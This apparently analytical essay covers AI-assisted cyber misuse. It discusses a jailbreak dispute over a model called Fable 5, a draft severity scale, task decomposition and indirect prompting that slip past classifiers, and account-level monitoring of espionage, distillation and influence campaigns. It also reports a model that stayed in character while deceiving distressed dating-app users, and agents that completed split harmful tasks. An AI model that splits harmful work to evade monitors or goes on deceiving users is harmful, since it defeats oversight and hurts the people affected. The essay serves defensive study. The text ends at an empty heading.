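On the public evidence, the directive looks disproportionate. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases, because every provider's safeguards have them. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that before Fable 5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic had disclosed this in the document it published with the model. When asked about the comparison with other companies, an official said that no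 other model had reached Mythos's level, so a small weakness in its safeguards mattered more. That is a reasonable argument for a stricter standard, but it depends on what the weakness allows users to do.

### Closing one wording

Anthropic fixed the problem even though it considered it minor. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In rare cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

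Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. The first prediction was too strong if it meant that no classifier could block the technique. The second seems right, since Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more often. Fable 5 was already hard to use for some of this work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that before the suspension, independent testers found the model refusing test prompts or passing them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

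The fallback makes the repair look odd in this case. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's test, so the user may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. The repair makes more sense as protection against harder flaws that only Fable 5 would have found.

The 99% figure also covers only one technique, and software developers have many ordinary ways to ask for work that involves noticing a flaw. In a hypothetical case where an attacker knows five other techniques and the classifier independently blocks each one half the time, the attacker has about a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the results would probably be related, because a classifier that learns to recognise one such request should also recognise some similar ones. But developers send similar requests all day, so a classifier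 that generalises well to other wordings will also block more honest work.

Some writers treat this as a mathematical certainty. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It attributes this to the inability of finite rules to cover the infinite ways of phrasing a request. But a single rule can cover endless wordings if it is broad enough, provided the provider accepts losing the legitimate work that uses them. A classifier that blocked every message containing code would have stopped the Amazon researchers however they phrased their request, but it would also have made Fable 5 useless for programming.

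Better training can reduce this problem, but not when a maintainer fixing her own project and an attacker studying it submit the same files and ask for the same repair. Anthropic could look beyond the request to some extent, because it required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. As Anthropic describes it, the new classifier didn't use that kind of information.

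### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

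Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how much it adds to what an attacker can do, and breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to build a working attack once they know the technique. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0, even if it is simple and widely known.

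Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find it at that time, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have given an attacker a large capability gain. The same jailbreak would give no gain today, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The scale can be applied to the Amazon technique using the public accounts:

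| Axis | What the public accounts suggest |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero for the flaws in the report, since weaker models found them too |
| Breadth | Above zero, since it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Mixed: the wording was simple, but the researchers also needed manual steps |
| Discoverability | High: it was easy to find and in the news within days |

Based on Anthropic's findings, the technique scores 0 on the first row, capability gain, so its overall rating is 0 even though the other three rows might have produced a worrying total. This seems right for the flaws that Amazon used. But a reviewer who considered what the technique could reveal in harder code might score the capability gain above zero, and then the simple wording and the publicity would count heavily. The scale would not have settled the June dispute, but it would have shown both sides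 that the technique still needed to be tested on harder code.

The draft also lists, as one reason to raise a jailbreak's level, that it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris made the same point about the request to fix code, but as a reason to leave the model alone. Being hard to patch makes a dangerous jailbreak worse, but it is a reason not to attempt a patch when the behaviour is useful and adds nothing to an attacker's options. The rule that stops scoring at zero handles this correctly if reviewers can't use their discretion to get around it, but the draft doesn't specify whether they can.

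Measuring severity against other available models has a drawback. Suppose five companies offer models that can all find the same flaw. A jailbreak of any one scores zero because an attacker could use the other four, so the scale gives no company a reason to act first. Still, a block by one company would do little, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The measure makes sense for a single provider, but a government that can set rules for all five might reasonably want a different one.

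Critics object mainly to who controls the scale and what it omits. Resilient Cyber objects that the companies drafting it would be rating failures of their own models, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, control it. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, so he has a stake in the outcome. He also argues that severity depends on where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, and the scale's four axes don't record the difference. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has had the same problem. US federal agencies long used its scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting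 a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system.

Anthropic still calls its scale an early draft. CNAS proposed a different one a few days earlier, with axes for universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion. Depth, which Anthropic's axes don't separate out, is whether a jailbreak works only for one reply or also through a conversation or a long agentic task. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the result. The companies concerned would then no longer do the rating, although the government was also a party to the dispute in June.

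## Asking a model to speed up an existing open-source tool

The Amazon researchers got security information out of a model by asking for a repair. A model can also help an attacker without revealing any such information. Suppose a user gives a model the code of a public, lawful tool that checks computer systems for known weaknesses. Security teams use the tool every day, but it checks only one system at a time. The user asks the model to make it check several systems in parallel.

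### What the safeguard can see

An input classifier receives published code and a common programming task. The reply keeps the tool's existing checks and adds code that divides them among several workers (copies of the program that run at the same time) and collects the results. An output classifier that compared the two versions would find that both do the same thing and the new one finishes sooner.

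In some cases, the tool determines whether the request is allowed. Anthropic prohibits improving malware, so Fable 5's classifiers should block a request to speed up ransomware. A lawful testing tool isn't malware, but classifiers with a wide safety margin might still catch the request because the code is about security.

The safeguard has no information about which systems the user will check, whether their owners have agreed, or what the user will do with the results. The user runs the finished tool later, on another computer, with a list of systems that never appears in the conversation.

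A more careful reading of the request doesn't help much. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating requests on five properties:

- how much of an attack the reply would carry out;
- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much security expertise the reply shows;
- how much it would help defenders;
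- how often legitimate users ask for such things.

The request for a faster tool would probably do well on this test. Writing parallel code takes programming skill but little security expertise, the user would still have to do most of the work of any attack, and defenders have good reason to make the same request. The framework deliberately leaves out the two factors that matter most here, the user's own expertise and the danger of granting such requests at scale. Linder and colleagues suggest a possible extension, which would measure the gap between what the user can already do and what the reply provides. But even this gap would be close to zero for a user who is already a security expert.

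### How much time the user saves

Suppose the tool needs 100 hours to work through the user's list. Five of those hours go to steps that have to happen in order, such as loading the list and merging the results. Twenty workers can split the other 95 hours of work and finish it in 4.75 hours, so the whole job takes 9.75 hours.

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as 1/((1 − p) + p/n), where n is the number of workers and p is the fraction of the job they can share. With 20 workers and p = 0.95, the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.95/20), or about 10.3.

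| Share of the job that workers can divide | Workers | Speed-up | Time for a 100-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1.9 | 52.5 hours |
| 95% | 20 | 10.3 | 9.75 hours |
| 95% | 100 | 16.8 | 5.95 hours |
| 95% | Unlimited | 20 | 5 hours |

The user can also run the tool for the same 100 hours on a longer list. If the steps that have to happen in order still take five hours, 20 workers can do 1,900 hours' worth of checks in the remaining 95, 20 times as many as before. Each check still takes as much computation, but a tool like this spends much of its time waiting for other systems to respond, so one machine may be able to run all 20 workers at little extra cost.

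The user's capacity has grown tenfold even though the model has supplied no security knowledge. This assumes that the tool's running time was what limited the user. If the user also spends 50 hours reading the results and deciding what to do with them, the whole project drops from 150 hours to 59.75, a speedup of only about 2.5 times. Speed is also less useful to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, since a burst of checks is easier for a defender to spot.

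### What the user has to know already

The user in this example has done the difficult thinking before the conversation starts. She knows which tool suits her aim, has worked out that its running time is the bottleneck, and can tell which results matter. Speeding up the tool would not help someone who had picked the wrong one, because the results would still be useless.

A novice who doesn't know these things has to ask the model for them, which usually means stating the goal. If the goal is to break into a company, the model has good reason to refuse. The expert doesn't have to mention the goal, because she has already turned it into a programming task.

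Models can be very sensitive to what users say about their purpose. Linder and colleagues describe two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. The actions included collecting stored passwords and deleting logs, so a safeguard that checked the actions themselves could have flagged both requests. A request to speed up an existing open-source tool includes no comparable actions to flag.

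A safeguard that reacts to stated goals therefore mostly stops people who don't know how to leave the goal out of their requests. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) predicted in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that criminals would learn to use models for the innocuous parts of their business without attracting attention. Some real campaigns have relied on ordinary-looking tasks.

### Knowledge and labour

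Knowledge uplift lets users do something they didn't know how to do, while labour uplift saves them work they could have done themselves, so they can do more. The faster tool provides almost entirely labour uplift.

An early Atlantic Council report, which included an experiment from June 2023, drew a related distinction between AI help that lets less skilled attackers get started or scale up and help that strengthens sophisticated attackers. But experts can also need help scaling up, like the expert with the slow tool.

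Chatbots from 2025 seem to have given novices a modest amount of knowledge. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which half of the 157 participants could use AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

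The novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, which suggests that AI helped them start more than it helped them finish. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) found a clearer effect by giving novices code that models had already written. With this code, the 38 participants got an average of 0.88 steps further than with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among those who completed tasks both with and without the code, the weaker performers closed about 47% of the gap to the best. A second analysis, which compared the eight tasks instead of the individual attempts, found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

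Getting an answer from a model is easier than checking it. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports that novices with AI understood unfamiliar programs about as well as experts did, but that checking the output still required knowledge of the field. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because its false alarms reduced trust and performance.

The evidence suggests that models help experts more by saving them labour. Hughes and colleagues studied cybercrime forums using a collection of more than 100 million posts. Coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, and mostly with generic programming. Low-skilled users found ready-made scripts more useful. The largest changes were in logistics and automation, such as running large numbers of fake social media accounts. The study covers what people say on forums and leaves out state hackers and serious organised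 crime, so it may miss the most capable users.

Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a commercial competition. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, also reports an advantage for experts, with large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The company has a commercial interest in showing that training still matters, and the teams that used agents may have differed from the human-only teams in other ways.

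Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity, described in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), shows something similar. According to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*, the least skilled users applied about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The higher-risk users stood out more for using AI on steps that require a lot of time, supervision or quick decisions. This looks like labour uplift, although the study covers only people whom Anthropic caught.

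### Where agents change the picture

These findings are already becoming outdated, because most of them concern chatbots that gave advice or code to a person who then did the work. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the challenges from the randomised trial to Claude Code, a programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck. Most of the human participants had failed the harder challenges after up to eight hours.

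So an agent can now supply much of the expertise that the user in the example needed. The challenges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so they were easier to attack than a real company's network. Still, models have kept improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models have solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December 2026.

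Expertise still matters when the model has strong safeguards. Such a model will probably refuse a novice who asks it to carry out an attack, as in the test of Claude Opus 5.5, but an expert can ask for one ordinary component after another. The safeguards restore some of the skill barrier that the agent removed, so they protect better against novices than against experts.

### Objections to worrying about such requests

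An expert could have written the parallel version herself, but it might take her eight hours by hand, compared with 15 minutes with the model.

| (invented numbers) | Time to finish one list | Time to finish 50 lists |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the faster version | 10 hours | 488 hours |
| The user writes it | 18 hours | 496 hours |
| Nobody writes it | 100 hours | 5,000 hours |

If she would have written the faster tool anyway, the model saved her less than eight hours, however many lists she checks. The tenfold gain comes from the tool, and the model is responsible for all of it only if she would never have written the tool herself. So the objection is mostly right for a single request.

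It weakens when she has a hundred such improvements to make. By hand they would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, and few people would do them all. With an agent, they would take 15 minutes each, or 25 hours in total. Agents might also take over the work that parallel code can't speed up. If an agent cut her 50 hours of reading to five, she would finish the whole project in 14.75 hours instead of 150, a tenfold gain like her tool's. Anthropic's severity scale accordingly counts speeding up experts as a capability gain.

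A different objection, the argument from counterfactual availability, is that a refusal achieves little if the user can easily get the same help from another model or a hired programmer. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that uncensored versions of popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already widely available. Attackers who use them have to supply their own computers and accept slightly weaker results.

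Slightly weaker results are good enough for routine programming, and a downloaded model can also write a hundred small improvements. The argument that users could switch to such a model therefore holds up better at high volume than the claim that the expert could do the work alone. It is less convincing for tasks in which an agent has to work reliably for hours, where the best models may have a real advantage. People also don't always switch as easily as the argument assumes. Hughes and colleagues found that cybercriminals mostly used mainstream products and that guardrails were limiting some of the harm. But those guardrails presumably work best on requests that look criminal, which a request for faster code does not.

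The strongest objection to refusing is that it would block a large class of ordinary programming. Developers make programs run in parallel to process photographs, forecast the weather and test websites. A provider could refuse only for security tools, but defenders rely on those tools and would lose the most. The objection applies as much to the hundredth request as to the first, because each one is still ordinary work.

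The provider may learn more if the agent also runs the tool. Linder and colleagues suggest treating assistance and execution differently, so that a model might write code for a user but refuse to run it. To run the checks, the agent needs the list of systems, and a safeguard could then detect that they belong to dozens of unrelated companies. It still couldn't determine whether those companies had hired the user, and a cautious attacker would take the code and run it elsewhere.

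A large number of requests can itself be evidence, because a hundred small improvements from one account may add up to something that none of them suggests alone. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers, in the study of banned accounts, expected the code and tooling that users build around a model to become a better sign of risk than individual prompts.

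## Misuse campaigns found by watching accounts

OpenAI has published reports on users it caught misusing its models since February 2024, and Anthropic followed in 2025. In many of these cases, the individual requests looked acceptable, and the companies detected the misuse from the volume of requests, links between accounts, or documents the users asked the model to edit.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

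In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

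The operators built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Much of the work would have been acceptable if this were true, and Claude had no way to check.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In its shorter announcement of the same name, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

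Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The report doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so it's unclear how long the attackers had, but they had taken data from some victims before the investigation ended.

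Some of the requests in GTG-1002 looked harmful unless one believed the story about security testing, such as those to try stolen passwords on a company's live network. A stricter classifier might have stopped the campaign, and the rules Anthropic later wrote for Fable 5 block penetration testing whatever the user claims. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began building early detection for autonomous attacks.

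### Checking Anthropic's account

The figure of 80 to 90% is a rough estimate that Anthropic inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The full report applies it to tactical operations, while the announcement applies it to the whole campaign, which would also include the human work of building the attack software. Much of what Claude did was also wrong. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

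Anthropic corrected another figure the day after publication. The announcement had originally said the attack made thousands of requests per second, but it made thousands in total, at several per second. The error doesn't affect the main findings, but it greatly overstated the request rate, which is evidence that the attack was automated.

A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can check little of the report. It names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities and industry partners. The company's incentives are mixed, because in the report it admits that spies used its product but also advertises the product's abilities and its own security team.

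Doubts of this kind have continued. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's September 2026 claims could not be verified. One social media post is weak evidence of expert opinion, and Anthropic had by then made some of its work easier to check. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes indicators of compromise for several operations. For a Russian espionage case, it also cites a July Microsoft report on the same method of theft.

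### Refused openly, helped in pieces

OpenAI's cases are closer to indirect prompting. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for pieces of code that also have lawful uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Investigators linked these requests because the developer ran several accounts and kept refining the same code across conversations. They also found posts about the work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups.

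OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone", along with translating a text or creating a website. It says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated interactions, so it can stop attackers without disrupting everyone else.

The same report describes two other cases in which the evidence lay outside the requests. In one, a group of Korean-language accounts was active in the same narrow time windows, and each account specialised in one kind of work, such as converting browser extensions or setting up private networks. The accounts looked like a team when viewed together, though any one of them could have belonged to an ordinary developer. In the other case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

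In all three cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the users new offensive abilities. The Chinese-language group behind the phishing messages mainly wanted fewer language errors and faster routine coding, which is labour uplift. This limited the damage the model did, but it also limited the value of banning the group, which lost a convenience rather than knowledge it depended on.

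A provider can learn more about a misuse campaign from a harmless request than from one its model refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also had it edit status reports, an ordinary clerical task. From those reports, OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, as part of a wider effort that seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

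OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes similarly careless users. They asked ChatGPT to write short comments, extract usernames and format data for worksheets. They also uploaded work reports that explained how to run fake social media accounts without being noticed. Users who edited their reports themselves would have been harder to investigate.

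Anthropic reports that an Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently against indirect requests, where the operator split the work into smaller sessions, though Anthropic doesn't say how much less.

The most extreme case in the same report is a network of fake dating apps. Claude played most of the people on them, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks to users who didn't know they were talking to a model. The operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception could not be seen from any single exchange. That seems slightly too generous to the safeguards, because in a few sampled cases, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model recognised the harm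 in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### Thousands of accounts copying a model

Volume matters even more when the user wants to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is common and legitimate, but Anthropic objects when other companies do it covertly with Claude. It disclosed the first such campaigns in February 2026 and by September had attributed further ones to seven Chinese labs.

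The copied exchanges covered programming, data analysis and logical reasoning, which are some of the most common uses of a model. Some of the labs' requests looked unusual because they asked Claude to reveal the reasoning behind its answers, and Anthropic has classifiers to detect such requests. The rest looked ordinary, since a request to fix a program is the same whether the sender wants the fixed program or training data.

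The labs spread their requests over many accounts. Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts and days shows how ordinary some of these accounts may have looked:

| Campaign | Exchanges counted | Period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
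| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

These averages assume that the counts of exchanges and accounts cover the same period and that the labs used all the accounts evenly. Even so, a limit on requests per account would probably have missed most of the Xiaomi and Moonshot traffic, because many honest users send more than 13 messages a day. The total becomes suspicious only after the provider links the accounts.

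Anthropic could link the accounts because the labs bought access through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards. Anthropic looks for irregular metadata (information about an account or request other than its text) to identify these services' accounts. It then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation, so that it can act against the whole operation instead of one account at a time.

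Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it names. It also has a commercial reason to prevent copying that it doesn't have for preventing malware. Still, the campaigns are useful evidence about detection, because finding them depended much less on recognising dangerous content than finding the espionage campaign did.

### How providers link and remove accounts

The cases suggest a common sequence, although investigators don't always follow it in order. First, something such as a classifier's flag, a suspicious payment or an outside tip draws attention to an account. Investigators can then work from a summary of the account's activity. Anthropic found the 832 banned accounts in its study through automated safeguards and human investigation, and produced a summary of each.

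Next, investigators look for other accounts with the same features, a step often called clustering. Accounts can be connected by shared payment cards, email addresses, servers, working hours, instructions or unfinished code. Each feature is weak evidence on its own. Thousands of unrelated people may use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location, but few of them will also be refining the same program at the same hours.

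The links can extend beyond the provider's own records. Anthropic found that about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms shared the same hosting and led back to one Claude account. It traced the account to a French advertising agency that appeared to sell political influence.

People then have to decide what the pattern means. In another case, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of freelancers in Russia who were developing attack drones. Eight showed only ordinary freelance work. An action-level safeguard would have had no reason to block those eight, but a user-level safeguard can treat them as the group's spare accounts. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group, presumably including some of the eight.

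After a ban, the provider can use what it learned to improve its classifiers and warn other companies. Sharing helps because users often combine several models. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI found links to one it had disrupted the year before and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting. Anthropic also told other labs about the dating apps, which used those labs' models to suggest replies and produce images.

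### A proposal to catch users instead of blocking requests

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in 2024 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that providers could manage catastrophic misuse mainly by watching accounts. It notes that researchers had made only slow progress against jailbreaks. But a group that wants a model's help with a biological weapon would probably need hundreds of answers or more, which gives the provider many chances to catch it.

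Redwood proposed a separate service for biology that would require a passport or similar identification. Several automated monitors would rank the requests by suspicion, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the provider would ban the user and inform the FBI.

The monitors would not have to be very good. Suppose the experts can read 0.1% of all requests, a misuser needs 100 answers, and the monitors select each dangerous request for review only 5% of the time. The chance that all 100 requests escape review is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider would catch the misuser about 99.4% of the time.

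The effect of a ban depends largely on whether opening an account requires proof of identity, such as a passport. A user who can open new accounts freely would lose about five of them over 100 requests, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't stop them. If each account requires a different real identity, the first ban may end the project.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous requests are 50 times as likely to attract attention as ordinary ones (5% against 0.1%). Indirect prompting reduces that ratio:

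| Chance that the monitors flag one request | Chance of at least one flag in 100 requests |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |

At 0.1%, the misuser is no more likely to attract attention than an honest researcher who asks 100 questions, and an expert who reads one flagged request may see nothing wrong with it. Watching users for longer helps only if misusers' requests differ from other people's, at least when read together. The flags may not be independent, since a user who finds a wording that the monitors miss can keep using it. Redwood Research accepted that its plan would fail against someone who could consistently get past both the model and the monitors.

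Redwood Research expected models to add to the damage from cybercrime mostly by making hackers' work cheaper, since thousands of people already hack for a living. A provider could therefore tolerate more missed requests than in biology, perhaps up to 100,000 if it wanted to keep the damage below $100 million. But it could not move programming to a separate service as easily as biology, and checking every programmer's identity might be impractical. Redwood suggested that providers estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks if it grew too large.

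Providers have since adopted much of this, though it is hard to tell how much Redwood influenced them, because banks and payment companies already used similar methods. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model resembles Redwood's suggestion for moderately suspicious requests. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as the resale of Claude, and bans accounts that don't provide it. Redwood wanted the identity check to come before anyone used the most dangerous abilities, which is closer to verified access. Providers also still try to make individual refusals reliable, for example with the classifiers on Fable 5.

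### What a ban leaves in place

Account monitoring needs a history of use, and users can do harm while that history builds up. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. Safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and it test-fired a guided rocket before Anthropic banned the group. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude why. By the time of the ban, the group had also built simulation software that worked without Claude.

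In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant ended the design help but left the system running.

The delay matters less for influence operations. A provider often sees the material while the operators are still producing it, before they have an audience. The network behind the 70 news websites had published at least 8,913 articles, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. A fake news site needs months to build a readership, while some of the data thefts in the same report took only hours.

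Banned users also come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024 and later found it using ChatGPT again, this time to generate fewer images and more video scripts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it had ready. Replacing banned accounts takes money and time, but that matters little to an organisation that can buy them in bulk. If the provider cannot link the new accounts to the old ones, it has to start detection over, and there are formal limits on what it can detect without such links.

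A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker mixed this traffic with the owners' own. The account history, payment details and identity were genuine but belonged to the customers. An identity check might not have helped, since the real customer would have passed it, and a ban would have cut off the victim as well.

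Users can also switch to models that nobody monitors. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) predicted that the following year attackers would run models on their own computers, where providers could not see what they did. This was partly right, since the Malian system ran on local models and the Chinese status reports mentioned them. But the 2026 reports still describe spies, criminals and propagandists who used Claude and ChatGPT, perhaps because the hosted models were better or easier to use.

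### Campaigns that nobody reports

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. This number doesn't show how well detection works, because nobody knows how many others OpenAI missed. A rise in the count could mean better detection or more misuse.

Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, has the same weakness. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, and one lab's choices support this explanation. The lab gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they had weaker safeguards. But Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers, and attackers who succeeded with indirect requests would be the hardest to find.

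Outside tips reveal some of the campaigns that account monitoring misses. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner alerted the company. Its own systems had apparently not detected an account that produced radio scripts and articles every day.

A provider could use such tips to estimate roughly what share of operations it detects. If outside investigators reported 20 operations in a year and the provider had already found 12 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60%, assuming the 20 were typical of all operations. The true rate would probably be lower, because operations that outsiders notice tend to be large or careless. Even an overestimate would be more informative to the public than a count of bans.

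## Experiments with monitors that see several requests

Researchers who write artificial campaigns know how many a monitor missed, which a provider can't learn by counting its own bans. They can also give a monitor the same requests separately and then together, and measure the difference the extra context makes.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined two models to write code with a deliberate security flaw. The combination succeeded in 43% of attempts, while neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%. Later studies have measured how often newer models help with the pieces of a harmful task and whether a monitor would notice.

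### How often agents accept the pieces

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents without an outside monitor. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated office with databases, code repositories, shared files and chat. The tasks include falsifying audit records, tampering with invoices and stealing data. Each agent received every task both as a single instruction and as a series of about six smaller ones. The researchers cleared the conversation after each smaller instruction, so an agent could learn about earlier steps only from the files and records it had changed.

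| Agent | Refused whole tasks | Refused split tasks | Fully completed split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

An agent counted as refusing a split task if it declined any one of the pieces. GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6% refusal rate therefore means it refused about 3% of individual pieces, if its refusals were independent. Such a low rate may not reflect poor judgement, because three guard models (classifiers built to label text as safe or unsafe) labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless when they saw each one alone. A person who checked 150 pieces agreed with each guard model at least 94% of the time.

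Agents that failed to finish a split task had usually made a mistake rather than refused. Completion rates may therefore rise as agents improve, although the strongest agents currently do worse than smaller models in the same family. Kothamasu and colleagues read some of the transcripts and attributed the worse results to overthinking, but they ran the strongest agents only once. They also gave the unsplit tasks to a small model without safety training. It did not refuse any of them but did not complete any either, so an attacker would need a capable agent.

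### A test that measures uplift

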